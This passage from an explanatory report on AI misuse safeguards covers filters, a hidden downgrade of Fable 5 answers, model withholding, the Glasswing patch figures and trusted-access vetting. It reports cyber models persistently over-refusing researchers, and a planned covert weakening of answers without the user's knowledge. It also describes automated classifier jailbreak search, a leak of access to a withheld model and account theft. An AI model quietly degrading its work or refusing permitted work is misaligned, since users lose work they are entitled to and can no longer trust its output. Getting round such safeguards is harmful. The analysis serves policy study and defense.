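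An announced downgrade is usually the best of these for the user, but only if the notice is clear. For a blocked request, the API returns a category such as "cyber" or "bio" and a short explanation, which a company can pass on to its customers. Anthropic says that in its own apps, editing the earlier message before trying again often helps.

Users can report a mistaken block with a thumbs-down in the Claude app or a feedback command in the coding tool, and API customers can fill in an appeal form. Anthropic describes the reports as a way to improve the classifiers, so they are more likely to help later users than the person who sends them. Someone who needs an answer soon is better off rewording the question.

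A false positive can also cost money. Anthropic charges for some requests that it blocks before giving any answer, and its developer documentation lists which ones:

| Reason for the block | Charged if blocked before any answer |
|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | No |
| Biology | Yes |
| Development of competing AI models | Yes |
| Attempts to extract the model's reasoning | Yes |
| Other harms | No |

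If the block comes partway through an answer, the user pays for what the strong model has already written, whatever the category. The user also pays for the fallback model's answer, at that model's rate.

Charging for blocked requests is meant to discourage probing, but it probably doesn't deter serious attackers. At Fable 5's launch price of $10 per million input tokens, a blocked question of 400 tokens costs 0.4 cents, so an attacker could try 100,000 such questions for about $400. Longer prompts cost more, but a well-funded group could easily afford them too.

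Toxicologists are the honest users most likely to have their requests blocked. Anthropic is willing to block some harmless biology requests because it measures few false positives there, but it doesn't count blocked dual-use questions, such as those toxicologists ask, as false positives.

### Weakening answers in secret

Anthropic's launch post for Fable 5 listed three subjects that would trigger a fallback: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using the model's answers to train a competing one). Anthropic promised to tell users whenever this happened. The 319-page system card described a fourth restriction that worked differently.

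*If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) reproduced the passage, which concerned "frontier LLM development", meaning work on the most advanced language models, such as designing the chips or software systems that train them. Fable 5 would still answer these requests, but Anthropic would make the answers less effective in a way that would "not be visible to the user". Anthropic could do this by altering the prompt, adding numbers to the model's activations to steer its behaviour, or fine-tuning a small part of the model. It expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

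The company restricted this work for two reasons. It didn't want to speed up other developers who might build equally dangerous models with weaker safeguards, and it expected the worst offenders to ignore its terms of service, which already prohibited using Claude to build competing models.

Neither reason explains the secrecy. Anthropic gave a technical argument for it in a statement that appears in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026). It said that people can probe a visible safeguard, so the safeguard has to be robust, which takes time. An invisible one can be narrower, which, according to the company, allowed it to launch quickly with very few false positives.

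*Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* describes how attackers can probe a visible safeguard. The UK's AI Security Institute had published an automated method that repeatedly changes a prompt according to whether a classifier flags it, and had used it to find universal jailbreaks against Anthropic's classifiers. Such a method gets much less information when the only sign of failure is a slightly worse answer.

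Commenters on the essay disagreed about whether secrecy would work for long. One expected Chinese developers to learn to recognise the weakened answers within hours. Another doubted it, since someone who has never seen the model's best work on a problem has nothing to compare the answer with. The second view seems more plausible for hard research questions. Honest researchers would have had the same difficulty, which explains why they were so alarmed.

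#### Objections from researchers

The most practical objection was that the safeguard could distort research results. Someone who tested how well Fable 5 designs training systems might have reported the effect of Anthropic's safeguard as the limit of the model's ability. A researcher who tried a new training method with Fable's help might have dropped a good idea because the safeguard had secretly made Fable's work worse. Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* adds that people worried they had paid for worse answers than they should have received.

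Safety researchers had the same problem, because much of their work involves training and examining language models, which is hard to separate from frontier development. According to the essay, almost none of those its author had spoken to could tell whether their work would trigger the safeguard, so they hesitated to use Fable at all.

Secrecy also removes the usual way of correcting a filter, which is for users to report false positives. People could report that "What is protein?" triggered a downgrade because they saw it happen. Outsiders also couldn't tell if the developer gradually widened a hidden safeguard.

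People were angriest about the breach of trust. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, the open-model researcher Nathan Lambert accepted that Anthropic was entitled to use visible filters, though he found them frustrating. But he called a model that becomes less intelligent without notice "categorically misaligned", and asked why Anthropic hadn't used an ordinary classifier for AI research as well. Goldman also quotes Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, who thought the "secret sabotage" strengthened the argument that AI companies exaggerate safety risks to justify monopolies.

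Anthropic's estimate of 0.03% gave little reassurance, even if it was accurate. Suppose that 5% of Fable's answers disappoint people for ordinary reasons, and that the hidden safeguard spoils another 0.03%. The safeguard would then cause only about 1 in 170 disappointing answers, but users couldn't tell which, so they would suspect all of them. thezvi similarly argues that a visible downgrade affecting ten times as many requests does less damage than a hidden one that makes a large share of customers nervous about using the model.

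The essay also asks why Anthropic didn't use hidden safeguards for cybersecurity, where misuse seems more urgent, if such safeguards resist jailbreaks better. If Fable pretended to look for flaws and reported only trivial ones, the hospital's security engineer would get the same misleading report as an attacker, with no warning not to rely on it.

#### The reversal

Anthropic backed down late on 10 June, the day after the launch. It said it had made "the wrong tradeoff", apologised, and promised that flagged requests about frontier development would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8. By the next day it had rewritten the system card.

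Anthropic also warned that users would see more false positives, because a visible filter has to be broader to withstand probing. One commenter on the essay soon got a downgrade to Opus while asking Fable to check and correct the mathematics in a published machine-learning paper. The commenter thought the work was good and, without the notice, wouldn't have known that Opus had done it. This was the kind of false positive Anthropic had predicted, and it shows how hard a hidden downgrade would be to detect.

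The extra false positives may not have lasted. By September, Anthropic listed frontier development among the categories with the fewest false positives and described the blocked tasks as a narrow set. This is the company's own measurement, but it suggests that secrecy saved at most a few months of work on the classifier, which was too little to justify the loss of trust.

*Behold Mythos!*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, objects to limiting AI development work even when users know about the limit, and compares this to Microsoft forbidding developers to use Windows to build competing applications. Telling users doesn't resolve this objection, which is about whether Anthropic should restrict this work at all, but it does let customers take their work elsewhere.

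### Routing to a safer model

OpenAI has used routing to give people in crisis better answers, not to send them to a weaker model. In *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), the company announced that when ChatGPT detected signs of acute distress, it would soon send the conversation to a reasoning model such as GPT-5-thinking, whichever model the user had chosen. OpenAI chose reasoning models because its tests showed that they follow safety guidelines more consistently and are harder to manipulate.

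With routing, a false positive may give the person an answer from a capable model but without the tone they wanted, which matters to people who chose an older model, GPT-4o, for its warmth. A false negative leaves a distressed person with a model that may handle the conversation badly.

The scope had grown by late September 2025, when Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, described a test that covered "sensitive and emotional topics" generally, in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025). Turley said that the system switched models temporarily, for single messages, and that ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that users got no notice otherwise. It also described a technical review in which one user found that the system often rerouted harmless personal messages, as well as questions about the model's own personality. Some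 users found the rerouting patronising.

The argument for secrecy is much weaker here than for Fable. Someone who is upset isn't usually running an automated search for prompts that avoid the filter, so a notice would reveal little. The notice might embarrass or upset people by telling them that software has classified them as distressed, but OpenAI could have used neutral wording or labelled the answer with the model's name.

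OpenAI also updated the default model on 3 October, with help from more than 170 mental health experts. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the update reduced unsatisfactory responses in such conversations by 65% to 80%. A better default model makes the router less critical, because a distressed person it misses is more likely to get a good answer anyway.

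## Holding a model back from general release

A filter has to work on the day the public gets the model, so a developer whose filter isn't ready can hold the model back. During the delay, defenders can repair the weaknesses that the model would help attackers exploit, and the developer can improve its safeguards. The delay is of little use unless they finish before attackers get a comparable model some other way.

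### GPT-2 in 2019

OpenAI held back a far weaker model, GPT-2, in 2019. GPT-2 could continue a prompt with several paragraphs of fairly convincing prose, and OpenAI feared that people would use the largest version to mass-produce fake news and spam, or to impersonate others online. When it announced the model in February, it published only the smallest of four versions, with 124 million parameters. It published a version with 355 million parameters in May, one with 774 million in August and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November.

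By the time OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model, it had found that readers often thought the model's text credible but had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Perhaps the delay gave people time to prepare, or perhaps the danger was small all along. The delay didn't keep the model scarce, because two Brown University graduates published their own copy of the full-size version in August. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, calls GPT-2 the canonical example of using time as a policy instrument.

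OpenAI couldn't undo any of these steps because anyone could keep a copy of the published parameters, whereas a company that runs its model on its own servers can widen access and later narrow it.

### Why Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model the company didn't plan to sell to the public. The company said the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled humans. The model had already found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's makers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw, in the security-focused operating system OpenBSD, was 27 years old. Another was in a line of the video software FFmpeg that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw.

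Users also needed little skill to get exploits from the model. According to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*, Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked it one evening to find ways to take over a machine remotely, and had working exploits by morning.

Anthropic expected other developers to have similar models soon, and some might release them without safeguards, so it gave defenders a head start through Project Glasswing. The launch partners were 11 large organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 others that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits for the model and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 2 June, announced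 the addition of about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare.

### Time for better safeguards

Anthropic also needed time to build its filters. It planned to try new safeguards on a less dangerous Opus model first and eventually to offer models of Mythos Preview's class to everyone. On 2 June it wrote that a general release would need highly robust safeguards, which it had not yet built and, as far as it knew, no other developer had either. One week later, it released Fable 5 to the public with cyber and biology filters, though the US government ordered it to suspend access later that month. Either the filters were almost finished on 2 June, or Anthropic settled for weaker ones than it had said it needed. Outsiders can't easily tell which, because the company had never said how good the filters had to be.

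OpenAI held back its Astra model for a shorter time. In August, after strong results in early tests, the company said it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cyber. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that OpenAI delayed the release and, within days, gave vetted defenders a more permissive version of the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's release began on 3 September, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI starts rolling out its next-generation GPT-6 Astra model* (2026), so the delay lasted about four weeks. That may be long enough to strengthen a filter, but it is too short for the world's software makers to repair much.

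### Found, reported and patched

An update on 22 May, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), reported the partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in their own software. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with Claude Opus 4.6.

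Anthropic separately scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects. The model reported 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them as serious. Security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic, checked 1,752 of those rated serious. They confirmed that 90.6% were real flaws but only 62.4% were serious, so the model's severity ratings tend to be too high.

Finding a flaw protects nobody until someone fixes it, and fixing was much slower than finding. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers (the people who look after an open-source project, often volunteers), who had patched 75 of them. The table covers flaws of every severity. The May figures come from Anthropic's public dashboard, as quoted at the time by Openwall (2026), an open-source security site. The later figures come from the same dashboard as updated on 2 November (Anthropic, 2026).

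| Open-source flaws | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Projects affected | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Flaws patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reported flaws patched | 6% | 12% |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The May count is the last before Fable 5 went on public sale on 9 June. So when the public first got a comparable model, though with filters, maintainers had probably patched well under a tenth of the open-source flaws Anthropic had reported to them. By November the patched share had doubled, but the number of reported flaws without a patch had tripled.

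These figures are uncertain. Some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, so Anthropic may miss patches. It sent 3,225 of the reports in the November count without an outside check, and some may be false alarms that need no patch. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) says the company lowered some totals in November after finding many duplicate reports, so the May total may be too high. The count also includes flaws that other Claude models found.

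Some patches also had nothing to do with Glasswing. VulnCheck, a security company, found several flaws on Anthropic's list that maintainers had apparently patched before Anthropic reported them. Another team, AISLE, had found one OpenSSL flaw and supplied a fix well before Anthropic's report. If people without Mythos Preview are finding the same flaws, attackers without it may be able to as well.

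Delays occur at every stage. Outside firms had checked 6,376 of the 37,966 possible flaws on the November dashboard. Anthropic says a serious flaw takes two weeks to patch on average, but that average can hardly include the thousands not yet patched. Some maintainers asked the company to send reports more slowly because they couldn't keep up. Holding the model back longer would help them only if they also got more people to write and test patches.

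Companies patch their own code faster than open-source projects do. In three weeks, customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a model on general sale, to patch more than 2,100 flaws, over 20 times the number patched in open-source projects by 22 May. Anthropic attributes most of the difference to companies being able to change their own code without waiting for a volunteer. Many of Glasswing's partners can do the same, so the 10,000 flaws in their software may have been fixed much faster than the open-source ones. But Anthropic's May update didn't say how many of those flaws the partners had fixed in total, which makes the project's most important result the hardest to judge.

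### The contractor leak

Withholding a model from general release doesn't protect against people who get access anyway. A small group from a private Discord channel for tracking unreleased AI models started using Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it. The Next Web, drawing on a Bloomberg report of 21 April, says that the group guessed the model's web address from Anthropic's usual naming pattern, with help from an employee of one of Anthropic's contractors. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*, adds that the group knew about Anthropic's practices partly from data that hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training company.

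The group said it was curious, and Bloomberg reported that the group hadn't used the model for cyberattacks. Anthropic said it had no evidence that the access went beyond the contractor's systems. But the group was still using the model two weeks later, when it gave Bloomberg a live demonstration, so evidently nobody at Anthropic or the contractor had noticed and shut the group out.

David Lindner, a security executive whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, thought a leak was bound to happen because thousands of people at the chosen companies probably had access. Even if each of 2,000 people had only a 1 in 1,000 chance of letting an outsider in, the chance of at least one leak would be about 86%, compared with 18% for 200 people. So each defender Anthropic adds makes the project more useful but also raises the chance of a leak.

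Lindner also concluded that China must already have the model, since a random online group did. That is a guess, but it is a reasonable warning about what a well-funded spy agency could do. Such a theft could be worse than the group's access, because Anthropic can close an account that outsiders are using but couldn't get stolen model parameters back.

### How soon others caught up

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures models' ability to carry out cyberattacks with cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks that a model has to break into. One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts, though the network was small and weakly defended.

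| 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview and withholds it |
| By 22 May | OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also finishes The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public, with filters |
| 3 September | OpenAI starts releasing GPT-6 Astra |
| 1 December | AISI reports that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into its hardest range in every completed run |

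AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports the GPT-5.5 result, which means that a rival had matched the first version of Mythos Preview on this test within seven weeks of the announcement. By then, a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished the range in 6 of 10 attempts. On 2 June Anthropic expected many other companies to reach this level within 6 to 12 months. That may still turn out right for most of them, but one careless company getting there sooner would be enough to end the head start.

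The December test was much harder because AISI built the range, Zero Energy, with stronger defences and no deliberate way in. Fakti's *OpenAI model solves Britain's toughest cyber test* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its full runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11. A GPT-6.2 Astra run typically cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). AISI had turned off the models' safeguards, nobody was watching the network for intruders, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Even so, Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* describes the two models as far more capable than Mythos Preview at finding ways into a network. By the end of the year, the best public models were well beyond the level of ability that Anthropic had considered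 too dangerous to sell in April.

Fable 5 and Astra both have safeguards, though, so their release doesn't necessarily give attackers full use of the models' capabilities. The more important deadline is the arrival of a comparable open-weight model, whose safeguards users can remove. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* describes AISI's attempt to measure how far open-weight models lag behind frontier models. On 70 short cyber tasks, GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 from February, a gap of four months. On The Last Ones it only matched Opus 4.5 from November 2025, a gap of seven months, though AISI considers this weaker evidence because it rests on fewer tests. For most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months.

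A gap of four to seven months from April would put an open-weight model as capable as Mythos Preview between August and November 2026. This is an extrapolation, and the real gap could be longer because Mythos Preview was an unusually large advance. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3, a later Chinese open-weight model, was well behind the leading American ones. Fakti reports that AISI thinks open-weight models might reach the December level in 2027. But if the extrapolation is roughly right, the head start was ending around the time of the November count, when seven in eight of the reported open-source flaws still had no patch.

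### Whom does withholding delay?

Commey's paper examines this problem with a mathematical model. A developer already has a dual-use AI model and has to decide how to release it. Three groups would use it:

- Sophisticated adversaries, such as a state agency or an organised criminal group, can steal a withheld model, copy its abilities or find a substitute elsewhere.
- Opportunistic adversaries have few such options, so they mostly depend on what is publicly available.
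- Defenders are the many separate organisations and maintainers who protect software.

The developer can control access through its own servers or a list of users. It can give selected defenders a head start and then publish the model's parameters. It can also publish them immediately, with safeguards or with hardly any. Commey assumes that sophisticated adversaries can remove a published model's safeguards, but that the safeguards still deter many opportunists.

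Each group finds a substitute for the withheld model after a random time, at its own average rate. Commey writes λ for this rate, in substitutes per year, so the average wait is 1/λ years. If the published model would add an amount *q* to a group's ability, then after *t* years immediate release has added, on average,

*q* × e^(−λ*t*)

compared with withholding. The exponential term is the chance that the group would still have had no substitute. In Commey's main example λ is 0.95 for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 for defenders. After one year, 39% of such adversaries would still lack a substitute and so would 50% of defenders. If the model is equally useful to both, releasing it adds more to the defenders, because withholding was holding more of them back.

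Release isn't necessarily better. Opportunists would hardly ever find a substitute, so they gain almost the whole of *q* from release, and nobody can recall published parameters if things go badly. In Commey's model, withholding does best when opportunists could do a lot of harm and sophisticated adversaries are slow to find substitutes. It does worst when those adversaries are fast and many defenders would make good use of the model. In the extreme case where a hostile state already has an equivalent, withholding deprives defenders of a tool without hindering the state, so the only justification for it is keeping the model from opportunists.

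Commey ran the model with 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Publishing with safeguards came out best in 43.6% of them, a head start for defenders in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3% and publishing with minimal restrictions in 6.8%. Commey chose the ranges for the assumptions rather than estimating them from data, so these percentages are not probabilities. Controlled access came out best in only 7.7% of combinations with narrower ranges, and in 32.3% with wider ones. The paper is less useful for choosing a policy than for identifying what a developer should measure, above all how soon each group could get a substitute.

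The choices in Commey's model also don't quite match Anthropic's. In the model, a head start ends when the developer publishes the parameters. Anthropic ended its head start by selling filtered access to Fable 5 on its servers, which counts as controlled access in Commey's terms. So we can't infer much from the results about whether Anthropic should have released Fable 5 sooner. Commey also leaves out the chance that a selected defender leaks the AI model, which Lindner thought was bound to happen.

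### A six-month delay

Suppose the developer of a new model finds a flaw in the server software that the hospital uses. The developer tells the software's maker and holds the model back for six months. The maker writes a patch, which the hospital installs after four months. If a rival releases an unguarded model of equal ability in month five, the hospital has already patched the flaw by the time attackers can use either model to find it. If the rival releases its model in month three, the hospital is exposed for a month, whatever the first developer does. If the hospital takes eight months to install the patch, it is exposed by month six at the latest, when the first developer releases its own model.

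Nobody knows these dates in advance, so Commey gives a formula for the chance that the patch comes first. If μ is the rate at which defenders finish patching, λ the rate at which attackers get a substitute and τ the length of the delay in years, then

chance = μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

The table applies it to the hospital, with τ = 0.5 and invented averages. The last column shows the chance if the developer never released its model.

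| Average time to patch | Average time until attackers have a substitute | Patch comes first: six-month delay | Patch comes first: no release ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 12 months | 73% | 80% |
| 6 months | 6 months | 43% | 50% |
| 12 months | 3 months | 18% | 20% |

If patches come quickly and rivals are slow, a six-month delay is nearly as good as never releasing the model. The hospital is probably exposed either way when patching is slow and rivals are fast, and a longer delay improves its chances by at most two percentage points. A developer in that position would do more good by paying people to write patches, since cutting the patching time from 12 months to 3 would raise the chance in the bottom row from 18% to 49%.

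In the table, as in Commey's model, protection ends when the developer releases its own AI model. But if that release has a filter that attackers can't easily get round, the hospital keeps some protection after month six, until the unguarded rival model becomes available.

### The people left out

Withholding a model denies people outside the chosen group its harmless uses as well as its dangerous ones. Mythos Preview had the highest scores of any model on several tests of ordinary programming, but for nine weeks nobody outside Glasswing could use it for that work.

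The risk for defenders is that attackers get such a model first. Anthropic wrote in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. Glasswing then had about 200 members, at most 0.1% of that number. It had chosen them for their reach. For most of the new members, a successful attack on their software could affect more than 100 million people. That is a sensible way to choose 200 organisations, and a small hospital benefits when Microsoft repairs Windows, but nobody in Glasswing was going to check the hospital's own booking system. Lindner expects small firms to fall furthest behind as attacks get more complicated.

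Open-source maintainers could apply for access, and some benefited from the donations, but for most of them the project mainly meant more work. Anthropic committed 25 times as much in credits for its own model as it gave to open-source security groups, even though there were already more flaws than people could repair.

Other countries had to wait too. All 11 launch partners were American, and Anthropic argued in the same announcement that the US and its allies must keep a decisive lead in AI. The June expansion reached more than 15 countries but left out most of the world. Access was uneven even within the US government. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* reports that the National Security Agency, which spies on foreign communications, was using Mythos Preview, while CISA, the agency that helps defend civilian networks, apparently had no access.

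In October Anthropic moved Glasswing's members into a broader scheme with three levels of access, for which security professionals can apply.

### A withheld model still in use

A developer that withholds a model from the public still uses it internally. Anthropic's staff ran Mythos Preview on more than 1,000 open-source projects while the public had no access to it. Any fault in the model's behaviour could still do harm during such internal use, and far fewer people would be able to notice it.

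When a model is on public sale, thousands of customers can check the developer's description of it. A model held back from release doesn't get that scrutiny, and Anthropic did more than was required to make up for this. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* notes that the company published a 244-page report on the model, its first for a model it wasn't selling. Anthropic also let AISI test the model. The version AISI tested first was soon out of date, and the newer one finished The Last Ones twice as often, which AISI knew only because Anthropic gave it that version too.

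Withholding a model also does nothing to prevent accidents inside the company. The OpenAI model whose agents broke into Hugging Face during a test was unreleased at the time.

### Safety or publicity?

A company that calls its product too dangerous to sell is also advertising it. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that in April Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, called Anthropic's promotion of Mythos "fear-based marketing". Lindner wasn't sure how much of the danger was real either. There was some evidence for their doubts, since UC Today points out that Mythos Preview did only about as well as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 on AISI's apprentice-level tasks.

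But those tasks were too easy to show much difference. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish all 32 steps of The Last Ones, where Opus 4.6 averaged 16, and Mozilla's 271 repairs were real. AISI doesn't sell AI models, and Mozilla had little reason to exaggerate the number of holes in its own browser. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, accepted the company's reasons on the day of the announcement. Altman, by contrast, ran Anthropic's main competitor, which delayed Astra four months later for much the same reason.

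Anthropic also benefited commercially. Through Glasswing, it gave some of the world's largest companies free credits for the model, after which they would pay $25 per million input tokens, two and a half times Fable 5's launch price. Anthropic could also decide which firms got the best available security tool. But it gave up two months of general sales of its strongest model, which made the program expensive as advertising.

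Whether outsiders can check Anthropic's case for withholding the model matters more than its private motives. Outsiders could check the danger, because AISI tested the model, and follow the open-source repairs on the dashboard. But they couldn't check whether the conditions for release had been met, because Anthropic never set a measurable one, such as a share of serious flaws patched or a test the filters had to pass. Without one, a company can end the delay when a competitor catches up, or extend it while scarcity is profitable, and give safety as the reason in either case.

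## Giving vetted users the unrestricted version

OpenAI and Anthropic both let security professionals apply for models with fewer safeguards, an arrangement usually called trusted access. It lets a developer keep a strict filter for the public without restricting every honest engineer, provided the developer can tell honest engineers from criminals.

### What an identity check adds

Vetting users can supply some of the context that their requests leave out. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) argues that risk depends on the user as well as the model, so the company should widen access according to who is using a model and how.

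In the earlier example, 10,000 people ask for exploits in a month, and 100 of them mean harm. Suppose they all apply for vetting, and the developer approves 80% of the honest applicants and 2% of the harmful ones. The permissive model then goes to 7,920 honest people and 2 criminals, so the share of harmful users falls from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 4,000. The stricter filter in that example stopped one more criminal but turned away twice as many honest people.

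In practice many people won't apply. If only 30% of honest users do, the developer approves 2,376 and leaves the other three-quarters of honest users behind the filter. A vetting mistake is also worse than a filter mistake, because a criminal who passes vetting can keep getting answers until somebody notices, rather than getting just one.

### An application to OpenAI

OpenAI began Trusted Access for Cyber as a pilot in February 2026, partly so that programmers whose requests had been rerouted could regain access to the stronger model. It is now part of Daybreak, the company's wider programme for defenders.

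If the hospital's engineer applies alone, they must verify their identity online through an outside service called Persona and agree to a policy against cyber abuse. If the hospital applies, OpenAI may ask about the hospital's security capabilities, its planned defensive work and the account it will use. OpenAI then weighs the applicant's identity, the risk, the intended use and how much the applicant could strengthen cybersecurity in general. A large contract doesn't guarantee approval for the most permissive model.

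OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) introduced two levels of access in August. The table's last column gives results on OpenAI's own set of advanced requests, such as building exploit chains or getting past a login.

| | Model | Intended work | Advanced requests completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | GPT-5.6 Sol with filters | Code review, patching, threat modelling | 1.5% |
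| Daybreak Blue | GPT-5.6 Sol without those filters | Finding flaws, analysing malware, responding to break-ins, checking patches | 2.0% |
| Daybreak Red | GPT-5.6-Cyber | Vulnerability research, testing exploits, security testing | 95.0% |

Blue removes the filters that run outside the model but leaves the model's own refusal training, which does nearly all the blocking on these requests. OpenAI had to train a different model to help users who need an exploit. Its previous attempt, GPT-5.5-Cyber, completed only 57.3% of the same requests, and researchers complained of persistent refusals.

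The 2.0% probably understates what a Blue user can get, though. On ExploitBench, under the standard limit of 300 turns, GPT-5.6 Sol with Blue access did better than GPT-5.6-Cyber. Sol evidently writes exploits in some settings and refuses in others, so the wording of a request still matters after vetting.

OpenAI forbids users at every level to test systems without permission or share their access. It also originally barred approved customers from using the models in services for their own clients. Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026) reports that in June OpenAI opened a partner programme that lets selected security vendors do this.

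### Anthropic's three levels

Anthropic's scheme used to offer one level of access and covered only Opus and Sonnet models. Since October it has offered three levels and included the stronger Mythos models, according to the *Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

| | What it permits | Who can apply | Users per organisation | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Malware analysis, incident response, checking whether flaws are real | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
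| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing, exploit development | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks, but currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None |

Individuals show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Red Team Access also requires evidence about the work. A company with its own red team (staff who attack their employer's systems to test them) must name the team's leader, prove it has a serious security programme and confirm that someone in authority approves each test in advance. A testing firm can qualify with an accreditation such as the NCSC's CHECK scheme.

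At every access level, Anthropic bans extortion, denial-of-service attacks, physical damage, mass destruction of data, and any request that states a malicious purpose. It also warns approved users that they may still run into refusals and blocks on work their level allows.

### Thousands of people or 40 organisations

In April 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI seemed to disagree about how many defenders to trust. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to about 40 organisations besides its launch partners. A week later, OpenAI said it was expanding its scheme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams.

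The companies disagreed less than the difference in numbers suggests. OpenAI's figures were a plan, and most of those people would get an existing model with fewer interruptions. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* reports that OpenAI at first gave the more permissive GPT-5.4-Cyber only to vetted vendors, organisations and researchers. Anthropic was also giving out a stronger model. Still, individuals could apply to OpenAI without an invitation, and Anthropic didn't open its Mythos models to such applications until October.

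### Vetting biologists

The Cyber Verification Program leaves Anthropic's biology filters in place, so biologists need separate approval. In late August, Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* said the company still limited biologists to Opus-class models but had enrolled the first participants in a scheme it was setting up with the US government. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program now gives approved professionals versions of Mythos, Opus and Sonnet that are more permissive about biology. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists that model among those professionals can apply to use.

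OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is for selected institutions that have service agreements with the company, and OpenAI reviews their biosafety and security controls before granting access. These requirements are stricter than those for cyber capabilities, where individuals can apply. This seems reasonable, because a mistake could do far more harm and most people who do advanced work on pathogens belong to an institution anyway.

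But institutional vetting is weakest against states, the adversary that most worries Anthropic in biology. Anthropic cites a 2026 assessment by US intelligence agencies that several states probably maintain biological or chemical weapons programmes. Such a state could apply through a real laboratory that employs real scientists and submit only genuine documents.

### The engineer, the criminal and the student

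These schemes work best for someone like an engineer on a large hospital's red team. The hospital can produce the evidence that vetting requires, and the engineer gets a model that writes exploits. The gain can be large. Jared Atkinson of the security firm SpecterOps says that GPT-5.6-Cyber took less than a day to finish work that earlier models hadn't resolved after weeks of intermittent effort. OpenAI chose this testimonial for its announcement, so it may not be typical.

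An engineer who works alone at a small hospital is worse off. The hospital can get Defense Access, which covers checking whether a flaw is real, but Anthropic reserves exploit development for Red Team Access. The hospital could hire a testing firm that has Red Team Access, provided Anthropic has separately approved the firm's work for clients. With OpenAI, the engineer could pass the identity check for Daybreak Blue, but the model might still refuse to write an exploit.

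The student may get a little more help than before, since OpenAI's basic level supports security education. But a student who wants to see a working exploit has almost no chance of being approved for a level that provides one. The criminal can't pass the check honestly either, and has to steal an account, recruit an insider or lie convincingly.

### Stolen accounts and dishonest insiders

Someone who takes over an approved account gets the permissive model without any vetting. OpenAI therefore set a 1 September deadline for individuals in Daybreak to start using a hardware security key, a small device that must be present at login. These keys don't work on fake websites, where a thief can trick people into typing a password. Mitchell (2026), in *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for cyber access*, reported that members who hadn't set one up by the deadline would go back to the default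 model.

Anthropic requires similarly strong logins for its two upper levels and will extend the rule to Defense Access on 15 December. It is also phasing out long-lived API keys, which programs send in place of a login and which anyone who copies them can use. These measures do little if the thief already controls the engineer's computer, which may be why Anthropic also wants Red Team users to work on devices that their organisation controls.

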